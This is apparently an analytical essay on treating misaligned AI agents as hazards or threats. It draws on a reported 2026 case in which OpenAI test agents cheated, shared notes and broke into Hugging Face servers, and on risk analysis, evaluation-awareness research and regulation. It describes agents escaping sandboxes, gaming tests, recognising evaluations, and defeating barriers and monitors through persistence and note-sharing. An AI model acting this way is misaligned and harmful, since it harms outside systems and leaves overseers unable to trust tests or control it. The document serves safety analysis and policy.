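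People who defend computer systems need predictions too. OpenAI closed the routes that its agents had been using in early July, and within days the agents were looking for new ones. This is what you would expect if you thought of the agents as wanting to pass their tests, but anyone who saw the routes as faults would have expected closing them to end the trouble.

The stance can still mislead an observer who is wrong about what an agent believes. Some of those agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer, so an observer who knew only that they wanted to pass would have expected them to submit it. They held back because they had wrongly inferred from a research paper that there was a check.

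A critic can accept all this and still call the goals a useful fiction. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems are really just mechanisms, even if it may help to talk about them as agents. It answers that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of that description is at least good evidence that they are agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similarly practical view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does.

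*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that agents built on language models could have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories. Some philosophers hold that thinking requires an internal "language of thought". Certain agents record what they have observed and what they want in English text files, which might serve as such a language. Psychofunctionalism, which ties mental states to the way human psychology works, may exclude these agents because their internal workings are so different from those of humans.

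The reply to Dennett's defenders is that people can attribute intentions to a computer because of their own habits of interpretation, whatever the computer's capacities, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a major problem in the use of AI, because people instinctively infer mental states in anything that can converse with them. The stance is also difficult to apply in practice, because a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The model may also respond to a description of a situation by playing a role, so an agent that writes about outwitting a guard may be imitating a thriller.

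This reply works well against people who credit a chatbot with a mind because it talks fluently. It works less well when investigators infer an agent's goals from what it did to someone else's servers, because its commands took effect without anyone interpreting them. Role-play doesn't remove the danger either, since an agent with working tools can break into a real system while playing a character.

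Researchers can also measure how steadily a model's failures point in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the scatter between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high, and 1 for a scale whose readings vary but are right on average. If a scale reads one kilo too high on average and has a variance of 3, its error-incoherence is 3 / (1² + 3), or 0.75. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have low error-incoherence.

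Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI risk. Errors became less coherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy. The researchers infer that future AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

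This is serious evidence for the hazard side, but it has limits. The models date from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Measuring bias requires a known target, such as the right answer or code that passes its tests, so the method is less suited to an agent that has abandoned its task. Scattered results are also compatible with a steady aim, as when a burglar tries a different window of the same house every night.

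Two of their other findings fit the 2026 cases better than the phrase "industrial accidents" does. Combining several attempts made the errors more coherent, and something similar may happen when hundreds of agents share notes. Hägele and colleagues also conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important. Both played a large part in the cheating at OpenAI.

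### Scrutinising a design as if it had an enemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, takes a position between the two arguments. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, he proposes that developers examine a design as if an intelligent adversary were searching it for flaws, but aim never to build an AI that is one. He writes that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, though he calls this a large "if".

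He explains the need for scrutiny with a comparison from mathematical logic. The builder of a bridge has to find one design that stands up:

There is a design *d* such that *d* stands.

The designer of a code has to find one that survives everything an opponent can think of:

There is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a*, *d* withstands *a*.

Having to withstand every possible attack makes the task harder to achieve. It also makes success harder to check, because a hundred failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail. Yudkowsky offers the bridge comparison only as a metaphor, and real bridges do have to survive many different loads. But unlike an attacker, the wind does not search for the one load that the engineer forgot.

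An AI system that is trying to score as highly as possible searches for ways to raise its score. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a machine with the goal of compressing the data it receives would take up science and art, since both find simple patterns in complicated material. Yudkowsky points out that the machine could score higher by encrypting a long string of zeros so that it looked random, then revealing the key, which would let the whole string be compressed to almost nothing. A machine could find this flaw without being hostile to its designer, if it searched more thoroughly than the designer had.

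An AI can be misaligned without malfunctioning. Yudkowsky makes this point about AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that programmers would train the machine by controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay noticed that it would gain more reward by seizing control of the signal from them. Yudkowsky says nobody can call this a malfunction, because the design does exactly what its mathematics specifies.

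He opposes ever building an adversary because he does not expect defences to hold against an AI far more intelligent than people. Security can keep a little brother out of one's files and, with great effort, make things difficult for a government, but he considers security against a superintelligence unobtainable. The first line of defence should therefore be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, with containment as a possible backup.

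He suggests applying what he calls the Omni Test to any design, asking whether the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. Agents that attack a stranger's servers to pass an exam already fail this test, even with far more modest powers. He writes that "the winning move is not to play," which is close to the computer's conclusion in *WarGames*.

Like Yudkowsky, Shah and colleagues put training first among the defences and security measures second, so their view is closer to his than the phrase "The AI is an adversary" suggests.

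In the comments under Yudkowsky's page, a reader objected that he was treating two problems as one. In the first, developers ask for X and dislike the result when a system fully pursues it. In the second, they ask for X and get a system that pursues Y. The reader agreed that the second problem was real but doubted that it resembled defending against an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y might pretend to pursue X, so developers would need to be as distrustful as cryptographers of any design that had only passed its tests so far.

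His answer holds for systems that can tell when they are being tested, but not for the agent that ran to where the coin used to be, because a single test with the coin in a new place exposed it. This kind of scrutiny also takes time and money, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He would insist on fixing every far-fetched fault in a space probe, but not in an ordinary word processor.

### Four senses of intent

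Much of the dispute arises because people use "intent" for four different things:

- A person's wish to harm, which means that somebody in the chain of events wants the damage to happen.
- Pursuit of a goal, which means that the source of the harm changes its steps in order to reach the same result.
- Knowledge that the act is unwanted, which means that it has the information that its developer, operator or victim would object, and acts anyway.
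- Malice, which means that it wants the harm for its own sake.

Lin and colleagues classify misalignment as a safety problem because no person wishes to cause harm. Shah and colleagues instead consider whether the AI knows it is causing harm. Kanneganti told The New Indian Express that nobody needs to imagine a machine with evil intentions, but the argument that a misaligned AI is a threat does not require malice.

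| Case | Does a person wish the harm? | Does it pursue a goal? | Does it know the act is unwanted? | Is there malice? | Hazard or threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-resistant bacterium | No | No | No | No | Hazard |
| Tiger | No | Yes | No | No | Both |
| Careless employee | No | Yes, but a harmless one | Usually not | No | Hazard |
| Double agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Threat |
| AI agent under prompt injection | Yes, an outsider | Yes, the outsider's | Usually not | Not in the agent | Threat |
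| AI agent that cheats on an impossible test | No | Yes | Often, judging by its written reasoning | No sign of it | Both |

The definitions of hazard and threat overlap, and two of the cases meet both. A tiger in a village is a hazard because nobody sent it, and a threat because it will hunt. The agent that cheats on an impossible test is a hazard because no person is using it to do damage, and a threat because it has a goal and can pursue it against a defender.

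Bacteria adapt to antibiotics without trying to evade them, so adaptation alone does not establish intent. Repeated use of the same antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so doctors have to think ahead about how an infection will respond to treatment. A defender may therefore have to plan for adaptation even where there is no intent in any of the four senses.

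The careless employee has a goal too, perhaps to get home on time, but does not pursue it against anyone. Security staff would still list him under insider threat, a term that covers mistakes as well as betrayal. If he deliberately skips a security check to save ten minutes, he becomes the closest human counterpart to the cheating agent, because he knows his employer would object but does not want to harm anybody. Even a double agent, who does mean to harm the side that employs him, may act for money or out of conviction rather than malice.

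In a prompt injection attack, an outsider intends the harm and the agent carries it out, typically because it mistakes the hostile text for a legitimate instruction. The defender's adversary is the person who wrote the text, who can study the defences and rewrite it to get past them. To the victim, this may look the same as an agent acting without any outsider, as Hugging Face's first guesses about its intruder showed.

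The main difference between the cheating agent and the tiger is that the agent has information that its act is unwanted. Of the four senses, this one matters most to a defender because it gives the system a reason to conceal the act. Whether a model has this information is hard to establish from its written reasoning alone. A tiger goes through a gap in its fence when it finds one, so a year without an escape is good evidence that the fence is sound. An agent with a reason to conceal what it does may wait until an inspection is over, so a year without incidents is poor evidence that it is safe to trust.

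## How risk calculations change when the source of harm adapts

Most methods of estimating risk rely on the source of harm behaving the same way while people study it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) used two devils to explain when this assumption is reasonable. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion in which evil is a power of its own, is determined to win. He bluffs, keeps his methods secret, and changes them when somebody begins to work them out. The Augustinian devil, named after Saint Augustine, who thought of evil as an absence of good, is only "the measure of our own weakness". His methods can be very hard to work out, but he does not then change them to cause more confusion.

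Wiener thought nature was the second kind of devil. A physicist can repeat an experiment for years without nature changing in response to his method, so one good day in the laboratory can make up for many bad ones. A chess player has an opponent who is waiting for a mistake, so his worst moments matter more than his best. Wiener thought scientists' habit of expecting an honourable enemy made them easy to fool in war and politics.

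### The dispute over terrorism

The standard formula for risk suits the Augustinian devil:

Risk = probability × consequence

If a boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in a year, and a burst would cost £200,000, the risk is £200 a year. The owner can compare this with the price of a new valve, and his calculation doesn't change the chance of a burst. Probabilistic risk assessment applies the same idea to all the ways a large system, such as a nuclear reactor, could fail.

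After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used a version of the formula for terrorism:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens. Suppose a warehouse leaves its gate unlocked one night in ten, and a thief comes one night in ten. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of theft on any night. But a thief who watches the gate will come on the nights when it is unlocked, so the chance is actually 10%. An analyst could get the right answer by setting vulnerability at 100%, but only if he already knew how the thief chose his nights. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that methods based on this formula could misdirect spending on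 defence. Links between the three terms, like the one at the warehouse, can even reverse the order in which the formula ranks targets.

The National Research Council made a related criticism in its 2008 review of a government assessment of bioterrorism. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and relied on experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to make each choice leading to an attack. The review found that this treated terrorists' decisions like natural disasters. If experts put the chance of an anthrax attack at 20%, for instance, that number stays the same after the government stockpiles a vaccine. The review recommended that the probability of an adversary's choice be "an output of analysis, not an input". A model that calculates the choice from what the terrorists want and know would lower the figure for anthrax and raise it for something else. The review also found mathematical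 errors and advised against using the assessment until the government had corrected its faults.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended such estimates in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and engineered systems. A rough estimate of expected losses could therefore still be a useful first indicator. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) partly supported them by accepting risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. That function need not be a product, so a person can accept the framework and still object to multiplying the three.

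*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and chooses the third attack, because the defender may be ready for the top two and the bottom two may be too difficult. Any ranking the experts produce will then be wrong, however skilled they are. An attacker unsure of his own chances might instead choose whichever attack the experts ranked as most likely to succeed, and then any ranking would come true.

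Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 505 times in 1,100 (46%) and attacks of type B 110 times in 1,011 (11%), so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But the attackers know that elite members carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary members most of the B attacks:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
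|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups, so if the new defences push the elite attackers towards B, those attackers will succeed more often than before. An AI laboratory that combined results from its stronger and weaker models could make the same mistake when deciding which of its defences to improve.

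Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown methods from such small examples would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right on both points, but disproving the formula does not show that their preferred methods would work better in practice.

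Ezell also mentioned a US military system for forecasting crises, with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of it that found simple models could come close to the target by relying largely on past events. Such models missed every new conflict. Accuracy is a poor measure for AI incidents for the same reason. At the laboratory that reportedly had six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, a forecaster who always predicted no incident would have been right 99.996% of the time.

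### Planning for what an attacker may find out

Brown and Cox use another example to show how a defender can plan without knowing what the attacker knows. An attacker can strike one of two ports, A or B. Both sides know that an attack on A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so the obvious advice is to protect B.

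Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. He attacks B if it will, and otherwise tries A. The best defence depends on what he can find out, as these expected deaths show:

| What the attacker can find out | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

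(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would work.) Brown and Cox recommend the choice whose worst case is least bad. Here that means protecting both ports lightly, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000.

Their numbers do not support their suggestion that the risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both ports and so calls off attacks that would fail. An attacker who can find out nothing always attacks, and succeeds 60% of the time. One who can investigate both ports attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds. A defender who counted attempts would see an improvement even though more attacks were succeeding. The same could happen with AI agents that become better at judging which attempts are worth making.

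Game theory offers a more formal way to calculate the attacker's choice. In a simple version, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that gives the defender the best result after that response. Cox recommends such models in a passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The National Research Council also included a game-theoretic model among its three suggestions.

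Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, list several objections to game theory. It usually assumes that each side knows what the other believes and can calculate without limit. It also tends to lead to expensive defences, because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damage possible. The cautious choice at the ports, protecting both lightly, has a similar drawback. If the attacker can in fact find out nothing, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B.

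Their alternative is for the defender to put probabilities on what the opponent wants, knows and can do, calculate the opponent's likely choices from these, and then choose the defence with the best expected result. Suppose the defender is sure that the attacker cannot investigate A, and thinks there is a probability *q* that he can investigate B. The expected deaths are:

Protect B heavily: 60,000 + 120,000*q*

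Protect both lightly: 120,000 + 24,000*q*

These are equal when *q* is 62.5%, so the defender should protect B only if *q* is lower than that. This shows that *q* matters most, but somebody still has to estimate it. Brown and Cox would doubt that an expert's guess about *q* was much more useful than a guess about the attack itself. Some safety engineers avoid this problem by analysing hazards without probabilities.

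Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: what will happen once both sides have acted, what the opponent wants and believes, and how the opponent makes decisions. The last kind is especially large with AI agents. Few defenders would have guessed that agents that already had a correct answer would attack another company because of a check that did not exist. But a developer can run the same agent thousands of times from the same starting point and count how often it makes each choice, which nobody can do with a terrorist.

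*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) extends a risk assessment method from engineering to AI. It has assessors consider strategic deception and harmful coordination between systems, along with more ordinary failures. Listing these risks is a start, but adaptation also changes how the probabilities combine.

### Barriers and repeated tries

Suppose that three independent barriers stand between an agent and the internet, and that each fails on 1% of tries. If all three must fail at once by chance, the probability is:

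0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 tries on average, all three fail together once in a million tries. An agent that can keep its progress can get through them one at a time, which takes an average of 100 tries per barrier and 300 in total. Adding a fourth barrier of the same quality would raise the average to 100 million tries if all the barriers must fail together, but only to 400 for the agent that keeps its progress.

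This calculation assumes that every try has a 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. It also assumes that nobody repairs a barrier or stops the agent, and that getting past one barrier doesn't change how hard the others are to get past.

The figure of 1% could instead mean that only one barrier in a hundred has a weakness. An agent facing any of the others would be stopped on its thousandth try just as on its first. A tester who tries each of many barriers once would see a 1% failure rate in either case, so he has to try the same barrier repeatedly to tell the two apart. Real barriers probably fall between these cases, with a few weaknesses that take some searching to find.

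An extra barrier can also weaken the others. Arbital gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine. In 1926, its designers added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels. This looked like more protection, but it meant the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which helped codebreakers.

Small failures also become more serious when the source of harm can keep its progress. In a story that Arbital quotes, companies sent automatic emails from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, presumably expecting any replies to go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat every crash as a security flaw, even if nobody can see how an attacker would use it. By the same reasoning, a note that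 an agent leaves in a shared store deserves attention before any agent has used it to break into anything.

The defender's best option may be to stop the agent before it has had 300 tries. If staff notice 1% of failed tries and shut the agent down whenever they do, it gets past all three barriers about 13% of the time. If they notice 10%, this falls to about 0.08%. Adding a fourth barrier instead would only halve the 13%. But noticing a failed try helps only if staff act on it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the staff on call let the run continue.

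### Choosing the weakest route

Agents can also choose which route to try. Suppose there are three routes out of a test environment, and their defences fail 0.1%, 0.1% and 5% of the time. A source of harm that arrives at one of the routes at random, such as a software fault, gets through 1.7% of the time, the average of the three. An agent that knows which route is weakest always takes it, and gets through 5% of the time.

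The average can also make a bad defence look good. If the developer added 97 more routes, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, the random source would get through only about 0.15% of the time, a more than tenfold improvement. The agent would still succeed 5% of the time. To lower that rate, the developer has to repair the weakest route, then whichever route becomes the weakest.

An agent that does not know which route is weakest does no better at first than the random source. It can improve if it gets enough tries to compare the routes, or if another agent has already compared them.

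### Tests that a system can recognise

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, it would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This reasoning is sound only if the system behaves alike in tests and in use. Suppose that it recognises some tests and always behaves well in those. The rate that testers see is then:

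Observed rate = true rate × share of tests it does not recognise

If the system recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them, a true misbehaviour rate of 10% appears as 1%, so 300 clean tests put the upper limit on the true rate near 10%, not 1%. If it recognises 99%, even a system that misbehaved at every real opportunity would show a rate of 1%, so 300 clean tests would put almost no limit on the true rate. These figures assume that the system never mistakes real work for a test. If it sometimes does, it will also behave better in use, and the gap between its test and real rates will be smaller.

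Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of tests and real use from 61 datasets, and asked models to tell the two apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than chat tests.

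These scores cannot go straight into the formula above as recognition rates, because the share of tests a model recognises also depends on how much evidence it needs before it treats something as a test. Because the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, the results show that the models could recognise tests, but not that they would consider the possibility unprompted or change their behaviour.

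In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and tested them in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this suspicion reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the tests, so the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%.

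Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models are more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

In the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents knew they were taking a test but broke its rules to pass, which shows that awareness of a test does not always lead to good behaviour. A model's response to a test probably depends on what it thinks the test rewards. It may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of honesty, and worse if it suspects a test of hacking skill. Tests can therefore understate or overstate bad behaviour, so a developer cannot correct the results just by multiplying every observed rate by ten.

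### Within a run, between agents and through training

The calculations also depend on where adaptation happens. The best evidence is for adaptation within a single run, as when agents changed their approach after Hugging Face's defences rejected them. This lets an agent try again to get past a barrier, but the adaptation ends with the run unless the agent leaves something behind.

Agents at OpenAI also shared what they found on a message board, which is direct evidence of adaptation between agents. When agents share, only one of them has to find each weakness. Ten agents working alone would need about 3,000 tries in total to all get past the three barriers. If they shared their findings, and a way through worked equally well for all of them, they would need about 300. Sharing also makes it wrong to treat each agent's behaviour as separate evidence. If a thousand agents each misbehave 0.1%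 of the time and act separately, they produce one case on average, but the same average could come from hundreds of them misbehaving together on rare occasions.

Adaptation through training is slower, but it can affect every later copy of a model. The increase in cheating during OpenAI's training is good evidence that models adapt to what training rewards. That increase alone does not show that they also learn to hide from their monitors, which is the danger Shah and colleagues warn of.

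Training resembles the evolution of bacteria more than the other two do. Neither training nor evolution requires a plan, because whatever succeeds becomes more common. Wiener discussed how this can look like purpose, noting that Darwin's natural selection leaves behind the forms of life that suit their surroundings and that the British researcher W. Ross Ashby had explained learning machines in a similar way. Patterns that are close to stable last while others soon disappear, so the result appears purposeful although nobody designed it to be.

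Bacteria can also build up resistance in steps. If a doctor treats tuberculosis with one drug at a time, the bacteria that survive the first drug can multiply before they are exposed to the second. Doctors therefore give several drugs together, so that a bacterium resistant to one still dies from the others. All the barriers then have to fail at once, as in the first calculation. The nearest equivalent in AI training would be to run several different checks on every attempt from the start, instead of adding each check after the model has learned to get around the last one.

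A hospital can measure bacterial resistance every year, publish the figures and change its prescriptions, and publishing the figures will not affect what the bacteria do next. An AI agent, however, may read a published description of its own test, as the agents at OpenAI did. A developer therefore has to consider how publishing a test or a risk estimate might change the behaviour it measures.

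## What safety regulators would do and what they would miss

A safety regulator would treat an AI developer much like the operator of a chemical plant. Before the plant opens, the operator has to work out how the plant could hurt people and show that the precautions are good enough. Later, inspectors visit, staff report near misses, and investigators look for the causes of anything that goes wrong. None of this requires knowing whether anyone intended the harm, which is useful when AI agents break into a company and no person told them to.

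### Hazard analysis when nothing has broken

The work begins with hazard analysis, a search for the ways a system could do harm. Traditional methods look for parts that might fail, such as a valve that sticks. They are less useful in a case like the housing association's agent, where every part of the software worked but the agent closed repair requests while the boilers stayed cold. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) that traditional methods have succeeded mostly with systems that do not learn or adapt.

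They turned instead to STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STAMP treats safety as a control problem in which a controller, either a person or a machine, has to keep a process within safe limits. An accident happens when the process goes outside them. For example, a driver controls a car with the pedals and reads its speed from the speedometer. The driver also has to understand the situation correctly, since someone who thinks the speed limit is 50 when it is 30 can crash a car that has no faults. In this sense accidents in general involve a loss of control, and loss of control over AI is a new case of the same problem.

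STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is STAMP's hazard analysis method. The housing association could apply STPA's four steps to the repairs agent.

It would first name the losses it wants to prevent, such as tenants going without heating, and the states that could lead to them. One such state is a database that lists a repair as finished while the boiler is still broken. (STPA calls this state a hazard, which is a narrower use of the word than usual.)

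Next, it would draw the control structure. The repairs manager is the controller, and the agent and the database are the process she controls. She can pause the agent, and every evening she reads a list of the requests it has closed. A director above her set the agent's target.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions. STPA looks for four kinds, which for the manager's pause button could be:

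| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| She does not pause the agent when she should | It is closing requests for broken boilers, and she lets it run |
| She pauses it when she should not | It was about to book an engineer for a gas leak |
| She pauses it at the wrong time | It has already merged forty requests, and nobody can tell which flats they came from |
| She pauses it for the wrong length of time | She restarts it before anyone has reopened the false closures |

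Finally, the association would trace the causes. The manager might let the agent run because she believes a closed request means the boiler works. Since the agent writes the evening list, she cannot rely on it to discover her mistake. Her instructions may be to step in only if the number of open requests rises. Or she may press the button and find that it stops new tasks but not those already in the queue. Each cause suggests a remedy, such as asking tenants to confirm repairs by text message.

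OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 fit the first and last rows of the table. Staff let a run continue after an alert, and the company restarted its cyber tests the day after its repairs. An analyst using STPA would then ask what the staff believed about the agents and who had the authority to approve a restart.

### What STPA found about losing control of AI

Barrett and colleagues studied a simple loop in which people supervise a working system that contains an AI model. For each part of the loop, they asked how the AI could make that part fail.

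They describe 16 such scenarios in detail. Five concern the rules that supervisors follow. For example, a company may depend on an AI system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off, or a government may relax its rules after a quiet period that was only luck. Six concern what supervisors believe, as when a model behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. Four concern the AI system's own behaviour. The last concerns the check on who is giving orders, which a system might manipulate so that its real supervisor appears to be an impostor. The list includes both ordinary management failures and deception by the AI, so an analyst can use it without first deciding whether the system is a hazard or a threat.

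The framework's test case is an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb threats, while staff check a sample of its decisions. In one scenario, the agent can predict which decisions staff will check, so it handles those properly and neglects others. In another, the supervisor orders it to flag every message containing a certain term, and the agent does not comply because it works out that this would overwhelm the staff with false alarms. Forcing it to obey may increase the danger, so a regulator who measured safety only by obedience would misjudge this agent.

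Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, and many of its general entries fitted the case. This is modest evidence, because they invented the case and did not compare System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with other methods. They also cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might plant hidden weaknesses in software. He identified causes that less structured methods may miss.

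The framework does not yet cover much of what happened at OpenAI. It deals with systems in normal operation, not in development, and leaves out cooperation between agents. Its list would not have prompted an analyst to ask what hundreds of agents might do together. An analyst who drew the control structure might still have asked, because the drawing would have shown many supposedly separate sandboxes connected to one store.

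### The safety case and permission to operate

After the hazard analysis, the developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

For a test of hacking skill, the main claim might be that the agents will not break into anyone else's systems. A developer could argue that the agents lack the skill, that barriers would stop them, or that they would not try. OpenAI could hardly have relied on a lack of skill in July 2026, since it had removed the agents' filters to see how skilled they were. Its case would have depended mostly on the sandbox. A reviewer could have asked why the sandbox's only shared service had a route to the internet and why agents had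 been misusing it since May.

The reviewer needs the power to refuse approval. An aircraft maker takes objections seriously because it cannot sell the aircraft until officials approve it. The main American law on AI safety, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, does not require companies to get the state's approval before they train or release a model. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight.

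The developers also set their own standards. An earlier draft of the bill did not prescribe any standards for these plans, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final version likewise has companies describe their approach. This can make violations hard to prove. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

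The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The code's definition of loss of control, which Barrett and colleagues quote, lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals among the possible sources. European safety rules therefore already account for the possibility that a model works against its supervisors.

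Illinois has added an audit requirement, which SB 53 lacks. Audits can reveal whether a company does what it has promised, but a company that wrote the promises itself can pass by keeping weak ones. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told the Los Angeles Times that no single firm could realistically test for every way these systems might go wrong, and called for independent organisations to test them (*OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*).

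California may move closer to the approach used for aircraft. Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November under which the state would set minimum standards and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and use (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. A bill from State Senator Josh Becker would make large developers devote a set share of their research to safety (KALW, *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026).

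### Incident reports and near misses

Safety regulators want to hear about near misses because these reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. In US aviation, pilots can report them in confidence to NASA, which has no power to take away their licences. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a near miss came in May 2026, about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff saw the agents' notes and their forbidden internet access.

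SB 53 would not have required a report in May. It covers only "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or copies them out without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

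Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts in certain ways without meaningful supervision. These acts include cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, so regulators don't have to decide whether the model had criminal intent.

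Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, belongs to California's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The same office therefore receives reports of stolen weights, a typical security problem, and of loss of control, which is often a safety problem.

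The break-in at Hugging Face did not lead to a compulsory report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is partly because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking.

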